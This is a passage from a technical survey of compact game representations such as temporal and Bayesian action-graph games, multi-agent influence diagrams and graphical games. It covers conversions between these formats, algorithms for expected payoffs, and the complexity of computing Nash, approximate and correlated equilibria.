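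But the count for a lane after the last wave has all 20 decisions as parents, so an ordinary table for it needs a row for each of the 3²⁰ combinations of decisions. The induced MAID is therefore still exponentially larger than the TAGG.

Jiang removes the large tables with a method that David Heckerman and John Breese developed for Bayesian networks. Additional variables keep a running total for each wave, adding one car at a time:

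new total = old total + 1 if this driver chose the lane, and old total otherwise

The count after each wave then has only two parents, the count after the previous wave and the total for the current one. For the last wave, the previous count has 16 possible values, the wave's total has 6, and the new count has 21, so the largest count table has 16 × 6 × 21 = 2,016 entries. One can also split the payoffs by giving each driver one utility variable per lane, which is zero unless the driver chose that lane. The size of this transformed MAID is polynomial in the size of the TAGG.

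The claim that TAGGs can be exponentially more compact than MAIDs is therefore true only of direct MAIDs. *Temporal Action-Graph Games* acknowledges this in its abstract, which describes TAGGs as indirect MAID encodings with many deterministic chance nodes. A modeller who thought of the running totals could write the tollbooth example as a reasonably small MAID without using a TAGG. Koller and Milch's relevance graph would split that MAID into four separate components, one per wave, because drivers see the earlier counts and don't care about later cars.

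In the other direction, Jiang proves that any MAID can be written as a TAGG that is larger by at most a constant factor. The construction gives every option of every decision its own action node, so Tree Killer has one node for poisoning the tree and another for leaving it alone. Chance variables carry over unchanged. Each utility variable becomes a dummy decision with only one option, whose payoff function is the original payoff table. The construction uses none of the features that distinguish TAGGs from MAIDs.

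### Computing expected payoffs over time

As with any MAID, standard Bayesian network software can compute expected payoffs from the induced MAID once every player has a strategy. Jiang's algorithm is faster because it uses three features of TAGGs that a general-purpose method may not use.

The algorithm saves computation in two ways. First, each driver contributes to the count separately, a property called causal independence, so the algorithm can keep running totals and add players one at a time, as in a basic AGG. Second, later waves depend on earlier ones only through the current lane counts, so the algorithm can work forward through the game and keep only those counts.

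Suppose a smaller tollbooth has two lanes and two cars per wave. The first two drivers choose at random, and the next two take the emptier lane, or choose at random if the lanes are equally full.

| Cars in lane 1 after wave 1 | Probability | What the second wave does | Cars in lane 1 after wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | Both choose lane 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | Each chooses at random | 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 |
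| 2 | 1/4 | Both choose lane 2 | 2 |

After the second wave, lane 1 has one car with probability 1/8, two with probability 3/4 and three with probability 1/8. The algorithm can continue to a third wave using only these three probabilities, even though the four drivers could have chosen in 16 ways.

The third saving comes from context-specific independence. A driver's expected payoff is a sum with one term per lane, and each term depends only on that lane's count and the driver's own choice. The algorithm computes each term separately and ignores any variable that doesn't affect it.

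With a fixed number of lanes, the running time for the tollbooth game is polynomial in the game's size. In general, the running time depends on how much past information the algorithm must carry forward. If a decision in the tenth step depends on something that happened in the first, the algorithm must keep that information through all the steps in between. With many such links, the running time becomes exponential. When players with perfect recall move repeatedly, the number of cases in their strategies also grows exponentially with the number of their earlier decisions. The tollbooth game avoids this because each driver moves only once.

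Jiang compared three approaches on machines with 2 GB of memory, computing expected payoffs for 100 random sets of strategies in each game. The first two used the same standard algorithm for Bayesian networks, without and with the running totals. The table shows the largest games that each could handle before running out of memory:

| Game | Standard algorithm, induced network | Standard algorithm, running totals | Jiang's algorithm |
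|---|---|---|---|
| Tollbooth, five cars per wave | 1 wave | 5 waves | At least 20 waves |
| Tollbooth, three waves | 3 cars per wave | 6 cars per wave | More than 6 cars per wave |
| Ice cream, two vendors per day | 3 days | 4 days | At least 15 days |

On the smaller tollbooth games, Jiang's algorithm was about ten times faster than the others. It took 1,279 seconds for 14 waves, roughly as long as the standard algorithm with running totals took for five waves.

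Much of the improvement comes from the running totals alone. With them, a standard algorithm can handle the original game with four waves of five cars, which is far beyond what it can handle without them. The standard algorithm does worse than Jiang's on longer games because it uses rules of thumb to choose the order in which it processes the variables, while Jiang's processes them in chronological order.

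These experiments cover only the computation of expected payoffs. Jiang did not compute any equilibria of TAGGs, because there was no public implementation of the Govindan–Wilson method for games with several moves. The faster payoff computation could speed up Blum and colleagues' version of that method for MAIDs, at least when each player has few decisions, but by how much is unknown.

### Bayesian action-graph games

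Games with private information can be represented more simply if every player moves only once. *Bayesian Action-Graph Games* (Jiang and Leyton-Brown, 2010) introduces a format for Bayesian games, in which each player has a private type. A Bayesian action-graph game (BAGG) represents the probabilities of the types with a Bayesian network and the payoffs with an action graph. A player's type determines which nodes the player can choose. Different types can have separate nodes for the same physical action, so the chosen node can identify the player's type, and the payoff function can differ between types.

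In a Bayesian version of the coffee shop game, each player's type is their private cost of opening a shop. The action graph has a node for each combination of block and type, and its function nodes count shops regardless of their owners' types. With three players, eight types and three blocks, the payoffs for opening a shop take at most 240 numbers, while a table of payoffs for every combination of types and actions has 98,304 numbers.

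The usual goal is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which every player's action is a best response for each type the player might have. One can find it by converting the Bayesian game to an ordinary one, but both standard conversions are very large:

- The induced normal form treats a plan for all of a player's types as a single strategy. With eight types and four options (three blocks or staying out), each player has 4⁸ = 65,536 plans, and the table for three players needs about 8.4 × 10¹⁴ numbers.
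- The agent form treats each type of each player as a separate player. The example then has 24 players with four options each, and its table needs about 6.8 × 10¹⁵ numbers.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown compute the agent form's expected payoffs directly from the BAGG, without writing out the agent form's table. This is simplest when the types are independent. Suppose a rival has low costs with probability 0.6, and opens on a certain block with probability 0.5 if its costs are low and 0.25 if they are high. The overall probability that it opens there is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. After averaging every rival's strategy over its types in this way, one can use the AGG algorithm as if there were no types. The running time is polynomial in the size of the BAGG if any function nodes are sums or similarly simple.

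Averaging over each rival separately does not work if types are correlated. If a rise in rents increases everyone's costs, for example, one rival's decision to stay out is evidence that the others will too. The algorithm must then use the full Bayesian network. It still keeps running totals, but it is guaranteed to be fast only if the network is close enough to a tree.

Jiang tested the method on coffee shop games with random payoffs, using the Govindan–Wilson and simplicial subdivision algorithms. The games had three to seven players, two to eight types per player and up to 20 blocks, though not all at once. With Govindan–Wilson, the BAGG version was much faster than both conversions to normal form, which soon ran out of memory. With simplicial subdivision, the table for the agent form was too large at five players, two types and three blocks, while the BAGG version could still run. All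 the tests used one family of games, so they give little evidence of how the method performs on other Bayesian games, such as auctions.

BAGGs require a finite number of types, whereas economists often let a bidder's valuation take any value in a range. BAGGs also assume a common prior. Jiang suggests one could drop this assumption, since a BAGG stores the type probabilities separately from the payoffs.

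### Counting strategies

TAGGs and BAGGs seem to have no direct successor. The documentation for Gambit, the game-solving software that Koller and Milch used, describes file formats for AGGs and BAGGs but not for TAGGs or MAIDs.

The closest recent work is on teams. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) study models in which agents with private observations act over several time steps and share a single payoff. They divide the agents into groups whose members are interchangeable, so only the number in each group taking each action matters. If 8 agents in a group of 12 choose one action and 4 choose another, a single entry replaces 495 assignments of actions to agents.

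Earlier work had also counted observations and let a group's strategy specify how many agents take each action after each combination of observation counts. This shrinks the model but greatly increases the number of strategies. For 12 agents with two actions, two possible observations and two time steps, each agent's strategy consists of a first action and a response to each observation. That gives 2³ = 8 strategies per agent and 8¹², or about 69 billion, for the group. With counts, there are 13 ways to divide the agents between the actions at the start and again after each of the 13 possible observation counts, which gives 13¹⁴, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁵, strategies for the group.

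Karabulut and Braun instead count how many agents follow each of the eight individual strategies. Twelve agents can be divided among these strategies in only 50,388 ways, and if the number of time steps is fixed, this count grows polynomially with the number of agents. They also applied the idea to self-interested agents, each with its own payoff.

Their method requires groups of agents to have the same actions, observations and effects, whereas a TAGG can give every player different options and information. Their method also handles many agents better than many time steps. With a third time step, each agent in the example has 128 strategies, and there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ ways to divide the 12 agents among them. Karabulut and Braun's algorithm discards dominated strategies as it builds longer ones, which helps only if enough strategies are dominated.

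## Translating one representation into another, and what it costs

One format can replace another in a weak sense if it can represent every game the other can, and in a strong sense if it can do so without an exponential increase in size. For simultaneous games, the formats differ mainly in whether they can replace one another in the strong sense. One can expand a game in any of them into its normal form, and graphical games, MAIDs, game networks and AGGs can all represent any normal-form game.

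A faithful translation keeps the players, their strategies and the payoff for every combination of strategies. The Nash equilibria then stay the same too.

### Copying a table

A ten-player game with three actions each has 590,490 payoffs in normal form. If the payoffs follow no pattern, the other formats need just as many numbers. A graphical game can copy the full payoff table by connecting every pair of players. An AGG can do so by giving each player separate action nodes, for a total of 30 nodes with 3⁹ = 19,683 payoffs each. A MAID gives each player one decision, with no arrows into it, and one utility variable whose parents are all ten decisions.

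### A ring of shops

Suppose ten shops form a ring around a town square. Each chooses one of three products to sell, and its profit depends only on its own choice and those of the shops on either side. In a graphical game, each shop has two neighbours and a payoff table with 3³ = 27 entries, so the ten tables hold 270 numbers.

Any graphical game can be written as a MAID with one decision and one utility variable per player. The decisions again have no arrows into them, because nobody observes anything before choosing. Each utility variable has the player's own decision and the neighbours' decisions as parents, and its table is the player's payoff table from the graphical game. In the ring, each utility variable has three parents and 27 entries, so the MAID also takes 270 numbers.

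For the conversion to an AGG, Jiang and colleagues replace each player with a cluster of action nodes. Wherever two players are neighbours, arrows run from every node in one cluster to every node in the other. There are no arrows within a cluster, since a player can't choose two actions at once. In the ring, each action node has six neighbours, three from the shop on either side. Exactly one token lies in each of those two clusters, so there are nine possible arrangements, and the 30 nodes store 30 × 9 = 270 numbers. (The general formula for the size of an AGG gives a limit of 150,150 here, because it allows for every player choosing any node.)

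### Ten drivers and three lanes

Suppose ten drivers each choose one of three lanes, and a driver's payoff depends only on how many drivers chose the same lane. The AGG has one node per lane, each with an arrow to itself. Each node stores a payoff for every count from 1 to 10, so the game takes 30 numbers.

The graphical game and the direct MAID both need 590,490 numbers, because any two drivers might choose the same lane.

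The AGG's saving comes from three features of the game, and one can add them one at a time:

1. Drivers affect each other only if they choose the same lane. If every driver has a separate node for each lane, a node needs arrows only from the other nine drivers' nodes for that lane. Each of these holds a token or not, which makes 2⁹ = 512 arrangements per node and 15,360 numbers in all.
2. It doesn't matter which drivers are in the lane. A function node for each lane can count them, so each action node needs only ten payoffs, and the total falls to 300.
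3. All drivers have the same payoffs. They can therefore share one node per lane, which leaves 30 numbers.

A MAID can match the first step by storing its payoff tables as trees, as in the tollbooth game. Count variables like those used there reduce the MAID to about 5,000 numbers, most of which are zeros and ones in the tables that compute the counts.

Converting the 30-number AGG to a graphical game, and then back to an AGG with the cluster construction, produces an AGG with 590,490 numbers. The pattern is still there as many repeated entries, but a program would have to search the tables to find it.

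The ranking changes when a player's payoff is a sum of smaller payoffs. In the earlier example, ten firms each bargain separately with the nine others. A MAID can give each firm nine utility variables, one per bargain, with nine entries each, for a total of 810 numbers. In the AGG, Jiang and colleagues use two function nodes for each pair of firms, one for each firm's payoff from their bargain. A firm's action nodes add up the nine function nodes that hold its own payoffs. This also takes 810 numbers, not counting the weights in the sums, which are all 1. A graphical game has only one table per player, so it cannot store the payoffs from each bargain separately.

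| Ten players, three actions each | Ring of shops | Choice of lane | Separate bargains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal form | 590,490 | 590,490 | 590,490 |
| Graphical game | 270 | 590,490 | 590,490 |
| Direct MAID | 270 | 590,490 | 810 |
| AGG | 270 | 30 | 810 |

### Equal size, unequal help

The three compact formats are equally small for the ring, but they are not equally useful for finding an equilibrium. Koller and Milch's divide-and-conquer algorithm splits a MAID into parts that can be solved in turn. Each shop in the ring has to predict what both neighbours will sell, so neighbouring shops' decisions rely on each other. The relevance graph therefore has arrows in both directions all the way round the ring, which puts all ten decisions in one strongly connected component that the algorithm cannot split.

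With only one component, the algorithm converts the whole MAID into a game tree with 59,049 leaves. Each leaf has ten payoffs, so the total is again 590,490.

Methods that use the graph of players do better. The running time of the algorithm for pure equilibria described earlier depends on the treewidth, which is 2 for a ring, so its exponential factor is 3⁶ = 729 however many shops there are. Anyone who starts with the MAID can still use this algorithm, because converting the MAID back to a graphical game adds no overhead.

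If everyone moves at once, there are no chance variables and each player has one utility variable, a decision relies on another exactly when the other player's action affects the first player's payoff. The relevance graph is then the directed version of the graphical game with its arrows reversed, so it adds no information. It can still split the game if influence runs one way. For example, if the shops stood in a row and each cared only about the shop to its left, one could solve the leftmost shop's decision first and work to the right, but the directed graphical game gives the same order. MAIDs have an advantage when some agents observe something before they choose.

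Even then, the game may not split. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2011) studies teams whose members share one payoff but have private information. In one example, three firefighters are spread along a row of four houses. Each gets an unreliable observation of whether nearby houses are burning, then goes to one of the two nearest houses. The team's payoff is a sum of local payoffs, none of which depends on both the first and third firefighters. But each of them has to coordinate with the second, so all three decisions form a single component. Koller and Milch's algorithm then does no better than checking every joint plan. With two possible observations and two houses to choose from, each firefighter has four plans, so a team of ten has about a million joint plans.

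### Removing observations from a MAID

Graphical games have no observations, so converting a MAID to a graphical game requires redefining the actions or the players. Jiang describes two conversions for Bayesian games that also work here. One treats each complete strategy as a single action, and the other treats each information set as a separate player.

Suppose that each shop in the ring first receives a private signal about its own costs. The signals are independent, and a shop's profit depends on its own signal and the three products. If each signal has three possible values, the MAID gains ten chance variables with three probabilities each, and each payoff table grows to 3 × 27 = 81 entries, for a total of 840 numbers.

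If each strategy becomes an action, a shop has 3³ = 27 actions, because it needs a plan for each signal. The graph is still a ring, but each table now has 27³ = 19,683 entries. If each information set becomes a player, there are 30 players with three actions each. The payoff of each depends on its own action and on those of the six players who stand for the neighbouring shops, so each table has 3⁷ = 2,187 entries. The costs grow quickly with the number of possible signals:

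| Possible signals per shop | MAID | Strategies as actions | Information sets as players |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| 2 | 560 | 7,290 | 4,860 |
| 3 | 840 | 196,830 | 65,610 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 143,489,070 | 8,857,350 |

Both conversions grow exponentially with the number of signals, while the MAID grows in proportion to it. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues regard converting strategies into actions as mainly of theoretical interest.

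A shop's expected profit is a sum over the signals its neighbours might receive. Each term involves only one action per neighbour, because a neighbour never receives two signals at once. The large tables hide this pattern because they cover every combination of the neighbours' plans. Oliehoek and colleagues call the pattern type independence and point out that every game with private types has it.

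Oliehoek and colleagues' own format keeps the terms of the sum separate, with one term for each combination of types in each local group of agents. This avoids much of the computation, but an exact method that eliminates one variable at a time still takes exponential time in the number of types. An approximate method called max-plus, which repeatedly passes estimates of each action's payoff between the terms and the agents' types, is faster. Each round takes time exponential only in the size of the largest local group. Max-plus may fail to converge if the network has cycles, as theirs do. However, in random games where they varied the number of types, it found optimal plans, while the other approximate methods they tested found worse ones.

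The ring is also a mild case because the shops observe only their own signals. In the Road game, the graph itself becomes dense.

### When the conversion changes the equilibria

Treating information sets as players can also change the equilibria, as it does in Tree Killer, where Alice moves twice. In the ring, the equilibria stay the same if every signal has a positive probability, because each shop moves only once.

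Alice has one information set for the poison and four for the patio, and Bob has two for the tree doctor. The conversion therefore produces seven players, five of whom receive Alice's payoff. Suppose that they and Bob's two players behave as follows:

- The player in charge of the poison leaves the tree alone.
- The players in charge of the patio build only if the tree was not poisoned and the doctor came.
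- Bob's players call the doctor only for a sick tree.

With the numbers used earlier, Alice expects 0.16. Poisoning the tree would reduce this to 0, because she would then never build. The players who decide about the patio after a poisoning can't gain either, because their situation never arises. Nobody can gain by changing one choice, so this is an equilibrium of the seven-player game. But the real Alice could change both choices, poisoning the tree and building if the doctor came, and would then expect 1.28. The profile is therefore not an equilibrium of the original game.

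The conversion does not save space here either. A directed graphical game with these seven players needs 656 payoff numbers, while the MAID needs 14 numbers in all.

### Between MAIDs and trees

Converting a MAID to a game tree keeps the observations and the equilibria. Koller and Milch's procedure has five steps:

1. List all the decisions and every variable that someone observes before a decision. Put them in an order that agrees with the arrows of the MAID.
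2. Build a tree that branches on these variables in that order, so that every path includes all of them.
3. Put two nodes for the same decision in one information set if the decision's parents have the same values at both. In Tree Killer, the tree has eight nodes for the patio decision but only four information sets, because Alice can't see whether the tree is sick.
4. Calculate the probabilities for the chance branches. To do this, turn the MAID into a Bayesian network with any decision rules that give every option a positive probability. The choice of rules does not affect the result, since earlier decisions are already fixed on each path and later ones can't influence the chance variable.
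5. At each leaf, average the payoffs over the variables that the tree leaves out.

For the ring with three possible signals, the list contains ten signals and ten decisions, so the tree has 3²⁰ leaves, or about 3.5 billion.

Converting a game tree into a MAID requires deciding which nodes of the tree represent the same variable. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with their two taxis, the second of which sees where the first has stopped. The tree has one decision node for the first taxi and two for the second. A naive MAID would have three decision variables and two payoff tables with eight entries each. But the second taxi chooses between the same two hotels at both of its nodes, so a single variable with an arrow from the first taxi's decision can replace them. Each payoff table then needs only four entries.

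Hammond and colleagues give a general procedure for converting a game tree into a MAID and prove that it preserves Nash equilibria. The MAID may contain combinations of observations that can't occur in the tree, so several sets of decision rules can correspond to one strategy in the tree. These sets differ only in situations that never arise or in which everyone's payoff is always zero.

### Which format stores which structure

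The table below compares the formats by the structure they can store. "Direct" means the format has a feature for the structure. "Indirect" means the modeller has to add variables or store the tables in a special form. "Absent" means the modeller can represent such games only by listing whole strategies or by filling in tables that ignore the structure.

The column for AGGs includes function nodes and additive payoffs. TAGGs add up a player's payoffs over time directly, but other sums require dummy decisions. The two "indirect" entries for game networks are based on the assumption that game networks can use the same devices as MAIDs, which La Mura did not work out.

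| Structure | Graphical game | MAID | Game network | AGG | TAGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict independence | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Context-specific independence | Absent | Indirect | Indirect | Direct | Direct |
| Anonymity | Absent | Indirect | Indirect | Direct | Direct |
| Additivity | Absent | Direct | Absent | Direct | Indirect |
| Order of play | Absent | Direct | Direct | Absent | Direct |
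| Observation | Absent | Direct | Direct | Absent | Direct |
| Chance | Absent | Direct | Direct | Absent | Direct |

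## How hard equilibria are to compute in compact games

The equilibria of a compactly stored game can still take too long to find. Complexity theorists measure how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input, which for a compact game is the short description. An algorithm that goes through the whole normal form therefore takes exponential time.

### P, NP and PPAD

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking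 a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a method that is much faster than trying every group. Even in a smaller case, with 1,000 users and groups of 30, there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ possible groups.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but whether P equals NP was still unknown on 3 December 2026.

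Nash equilibria don't fit this scheme. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is trivial because the answer is always yes, and the hard part is finding one. In 1991, Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou also gave a reason why finding one is unlikely to be NP-hard. Suppose one could turn any logical formula into a game whose equilibria show whether the formula can be satisfied. For a formula that can't be satisfied, an equilibrium would then be a short proof of that fact, and most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

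Papadimitriou therefore defined a separate class, PPAD, in 1994. One can picture its defining problem as a search through 2¹⁰⁰ numbered rooms, each with at most one entrance and one exit. A short program computes which rooms come before and after any given room. Room 0 has an exit but no entrance. A walk that starts there can never return to an earlier room, because that room would need a second entrance (or, in the case of room 0, a first one). The walk must therefore stop, so there is a dead end other than room 0. The task is to find one, but walking to it may take 2¹⁰⁰ steps. PPAD contains every search problem that can be converted into this one.

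Nash's theorem follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves some point where it is. Brouwer's theorem in turn follows from Sperner's lemma, a result about coloured triangles whose proof follows a chain of rooms like the one above. These arguments place the search for an equilibrium in PPAD. The reverse direction, that an equilibrium-finding algorithm could solve every problem in PPAD, is much harder to prove. Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved it, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon showed that it holds even for two-player games. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player table is therefore PPAD-complete. Lecture slides by Daskalakis (2017) trace both directions.

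With three or more players, these results concern ε-equilibria for a very small ε, since exact equilibria may require irrational probabilities. Finding strategies that are close to an exact equilibrium seems even harder.

If P equals NP, every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, so a proof that equilibria are hard to find would also prove that P does not equal NP. The evidence for hardness is mainly that decades of work on fixed points have produced no polynomial-time algorithm.

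### From a compact game to two players

A 20-player action-graph game with half a million payoffs can stand for a table with 4 × 10²³, so one might expect its equilibria to be far harder to find than those of a table with half a million entries. Daskalakis, Fabrikant and Papadimitriou (2006), in *The Game World Is Flat*, prove that this isn't so in the worst case, up to a polynomial factor, if the format meets two conditions:

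- The number of pure strategies per player is polynomial in the size of the description.
- A short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications computes each expected payoff from the players' mixed strategies. The sequence can't use division, and the intermediate values must stay within bounds.

One can then convert the game, in polynomial time, into a two-player game in table form whose equilibria translate back into equilibria of the original. Graphical games meet both conditions. Basic action-graph games do too, because the algorithm that computes their expected payoffs, by including players one at a time, uses only addition and multiplication.

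The conversion first builds a graphical game that does arithmetic, using a technique from Goldberg and Papadimitriou. Each player in this game has two actions, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number. Suppose that players X and Y play 1 with probabilities x and y, and that a player Z should play 1 with probability z = xy. This takes one helper, W, and the following payoffs:

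- W gets 1 for playing 0 if X and Y both play 1, and gets 1 for playing 1 if Z plays 1.
- Z gets 1 for choosing a different action from W.

If z were less than xy, W would play 0 and Z would then always play 1, which would make z too large. If z were more than xy, W would play 1 and Z would then always play 0, which would make z too small. So z must equal xy in equilibrium. For x = 0.6 and y = 0.5, Z plays 1 with probability 0.3, and W plays each action half the time, which keeps Z willing to randomise.

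Similar gadgets add, subtract and compare numbers, and one can connect them so that no player has more than three neighbours. To encode a compact game, one uses a separate player for each action in the original, and that player's mixed strategy represents the action's probability. Gadgets compute the expected payoff of every action and compare the results, and their outputs feed back into the probabilities. The new game is in equilibrium only if these probabilities form an equilibrium of the original game.

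The second stage reduces the number of players. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou describe it in terms of lawyers and clients. Each lawyer represents many clients, who are players of the graphical game, and picks one client and an action for that client. Two clients can share a lawyer only if they are not neighbours and have no neighbour in common. Each client has at most three neighbours and so conflicts with at most 3 + 3 × 2 = 9 others, which means ten lawyers are enough.

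A lawyer might neglect clients whose payoffs are low. To prevent this, the lawyers also play a high-stakes guessing game in pairs, in which one wins by picking the same client number as the other. This forces them to pick all their clients almost equally often. A client's mixed strategy is then the lawyer's mixture of actions when picking that client.

The lawyers' table has polynomial size because the number of lawyers is fixed. But with a thousand clients, each of the ten lawyers would have about 200 actions, and the table would have about 10²³ cells. More careful constructions reduce the number of lawyers to four, then three, then two. Even so, the theorem is about how hard problems are, and nobody would solve a real AGG this way.

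The gadgets also work in the other direction, encoding any two-player table as a graphical game in which each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. Finding equilibria of such graphical games is therefore PPAD-complete, even though having few neighbours keeps their descriptions small.

### Settling for a rough answer

These results leave open whether an equilibrium is easier to find when a large error is allowed. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) settles this for graphical games with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. If every player chooses by tossing a fair coin, each gets at least half of the best available payoff, so no one can gain more than 1/2 by switching. Finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete for any constant ε below 1/2, so unless PPAD equals P, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a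 smaller constant error than coin tossing does.

They also consider well-supported equilibria, in which players only use actions that are within ε of the best. Someone who earns 1 from one action and 0 from another, and plays the bad action 5% of the time, loses only 0.05 on average. This is acceptable in a 0.05-equilibrium, but in a well-supported one it would require ε = 1. For graphs in which at most d other players affect any player's payoff, where d is at least 2, the threshold is exactly

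1 − 2/(2ᵈ + 1)

The threshold is 0.6 for d = 2 and about 0.88 for d = 4. At the threshold, a simple algorithm solves the problem. It finds players who have an action whose payoff is within ε of the best whatever their neighbours do, fixes those actions, and repeats until no such players remain. The other players choose their actions by tossing a coin. Below the threshold, the problem is PPAD-complete.

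The hardness proof uses players as the gates of a circuit whose wires carry 0, 1 or "undecided". A NOT gate, for example, is a player who earns 1 for choosing the opposite of its input. The essential gate, PURIFY, copies a definite input to two outputs and, if the input is undecided, makes at least one output definite. Deligkas and colleagues build it from d copies of the input player, which is why the threshold depends on d.

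These results all concern the worst case. Ortiz and Kearns's NashProp program rarely failed in their tests, even though the errors they accepted were well below 1/2. The hard games contain elaborate circuits, and there is no particular reason to expect these in a game about shops or landowners.

Better approximations are possible when payoffs are sums of two-player games, like those of the firms that bargain separately. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a 0.191-equilibrium of any such game with two actions per player, an improvement on 0.2. The hardness results that Deligkas and colleagues cite for these games only reach 1/48, or about 0.02, which leaves a wide gap between the two bounds.

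Another kind of approximation lets some players be badly off as long as most are satisfied. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos can satisfy about three quarters of the players in a large graphical game, to within any fixed error, if at most two others affect each player's payoff and the number of actions is fixed. It may be impossible to get arbitrarily close to satisfying everyone in polynomial time. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that the problem stays PPAD-hard for some constant error even if one may ignore some small constant fraction of the conditions. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated manuscript that sets out a proof of this "PCP for PPAD" conjecture. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, writing the same month, still treat it as a conjecture because they know of no independent check of the proof. Even if the conjecture is true, nobody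 knows the exact fraction at which the problem becomes hard.

Equilibria are easier to approximate in two-player tables than in graphical games. For a constant ε, an algorithm by Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta takes about n^(log n) steps on an n × n table, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. Rubinstein (2016) proves in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* that this running time is nearly optimal if the hardest problems in PPAD take exponential time.

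That assumption now looks less secure. It is modelled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a similar assumption about satisfying logical formulas. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science*, reported that OpenAI had announced a refutation of the hypothesis on 26 October 2026 and published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm behind the refutation will never, in practice, beat the standard method for solving such formulas. Refuting the hypothesis doesn't automatically refute Rubinstein's assumption about PPAD, but a fast enough algorithm for formulas would, because one can write "this room is a dead end" as a logical formula. The PPAD-completeness results don't depend on either assumption.

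### Pure equilibria and treewidth

Unlike mixed equilibria, pure equilibria need not exist. Georg Gottlob, Gianluigi Greco and Francesco Scarcello proved that deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even if each player has few neighbours.

A simple construction shows why it is hard to decide whether a game has a pure equilibrium. It starts with a formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. Each variable becomes a player who chooses true or false and always earns nothing. Each clause becomes a pair of players who earn nothing if the clause holds and play Matching Pennies if it fails. Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium, so the game has one exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A mixed equilibrium is trivial to find, because it is an equilibrium for every player to choose by tossing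 a fair coin.

Congestion games always have a pure equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. Alex Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Kunal Talwar proved in 2004 that the problem is complete for PLS, a class of problems that involve finding a solution that no small change can improve.

Pure equilibria of graphical games are easy to find if the graph resembles a tree. Treewidth measures this resemblance using overlapping groups of players, called bags, that are linked in a tree. Each pair of neighbours must share a bag, and the bags containing any given player must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the smallest possible size of the largest bag, minus one. For a ring of ten shops, the bags {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, and so on up to {1, 9, 10} give a treewidth of 2.

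An algorithm can then work through the tree one bag at a time, passing to the next bag only the combinations of actions that are still compatible with an equilibrium among the players already processed. This makes the ring easy, however long it is. A 10 × 10 grid, however, has a treewidth of 10, and by the bound given earlier, the exponential factor in the running time is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, even with two actions per player.

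Treewidth helps less with mixed equilibria. Elkind and colleagues proved that finding one is PPAD-complete for some two-action games with at most three neighbours per player and bounded pathwidth, a stricter condition than bounded treewidth. Deligkas and colleagues cite a similar result for sums of two-player games on trees, with 20 actions per player. Probabilities can take infinitely many values, so the information passed from one bag to the next can become very complicated. Rounding the probabilities to a grid, as the practical version of TreeNash does, keeps this information manageable but gives only an approximate equilibrium.

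For action-graph games, the relevant treewidth is that of the action graph. Daskalakis and colleagues give an approximation scheme that runs in polynomial time for any fixed error if both the treewidth and the number of player types are bounded. Players are of the same type if they can choose the same actions. Neither condition is enough alone. If the action graph is a tree but there are many types, finding a mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete and deciding whether a pure one exists is NP-complete. The same holds if all players are of one type but the treewidth is unbounded.

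### Correlated equilibria

The couple choosing between two films could also let a coin decide for both of them. If they go to *Lethal Weapon* on heads and *Wondrous Love* on tails, each expects a payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, and neither gains by ignoring the coin. This is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In general, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action, and nobody gains by disobeying.

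Correlated equilibria are easier to compute because the conditions on the distribution are linear. Let p(L, W) be the probability that the wife is told *Lethal Weapon* and the husband *Wondrous Love*, and so on. The wife obeys the recommendation *Lethal Weapon* if

2 × p(L, L) ≥ 1 × p(L, W)

Three more inequalities of this kind cover the other recommendations. Standard linear programming software can solve such systems quickly if the game is small enough to write out as a table.

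In a compact game, the linear program itself is too large. Ten players with three actions each have only 60 obedience conditions, but there are 59,049 unknown probabilities. Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden found a way around this, which they called "ellipsoid against hope":

1. Replace the problem with its dual, which has 60 unknown weights, one per condition, and 59,049 constraints, one per combination of actions. Each constraint requires the weighted gains from obeying to add up to −1 or less. No weights can satisfy all the constraints, because a correlated equilibrium exists.
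2. Search for such weights anyway with the ellipsoid method. It encloses the candidates in an ellipsoid, tests the centre, and cuts away a part that can't contain a solution.
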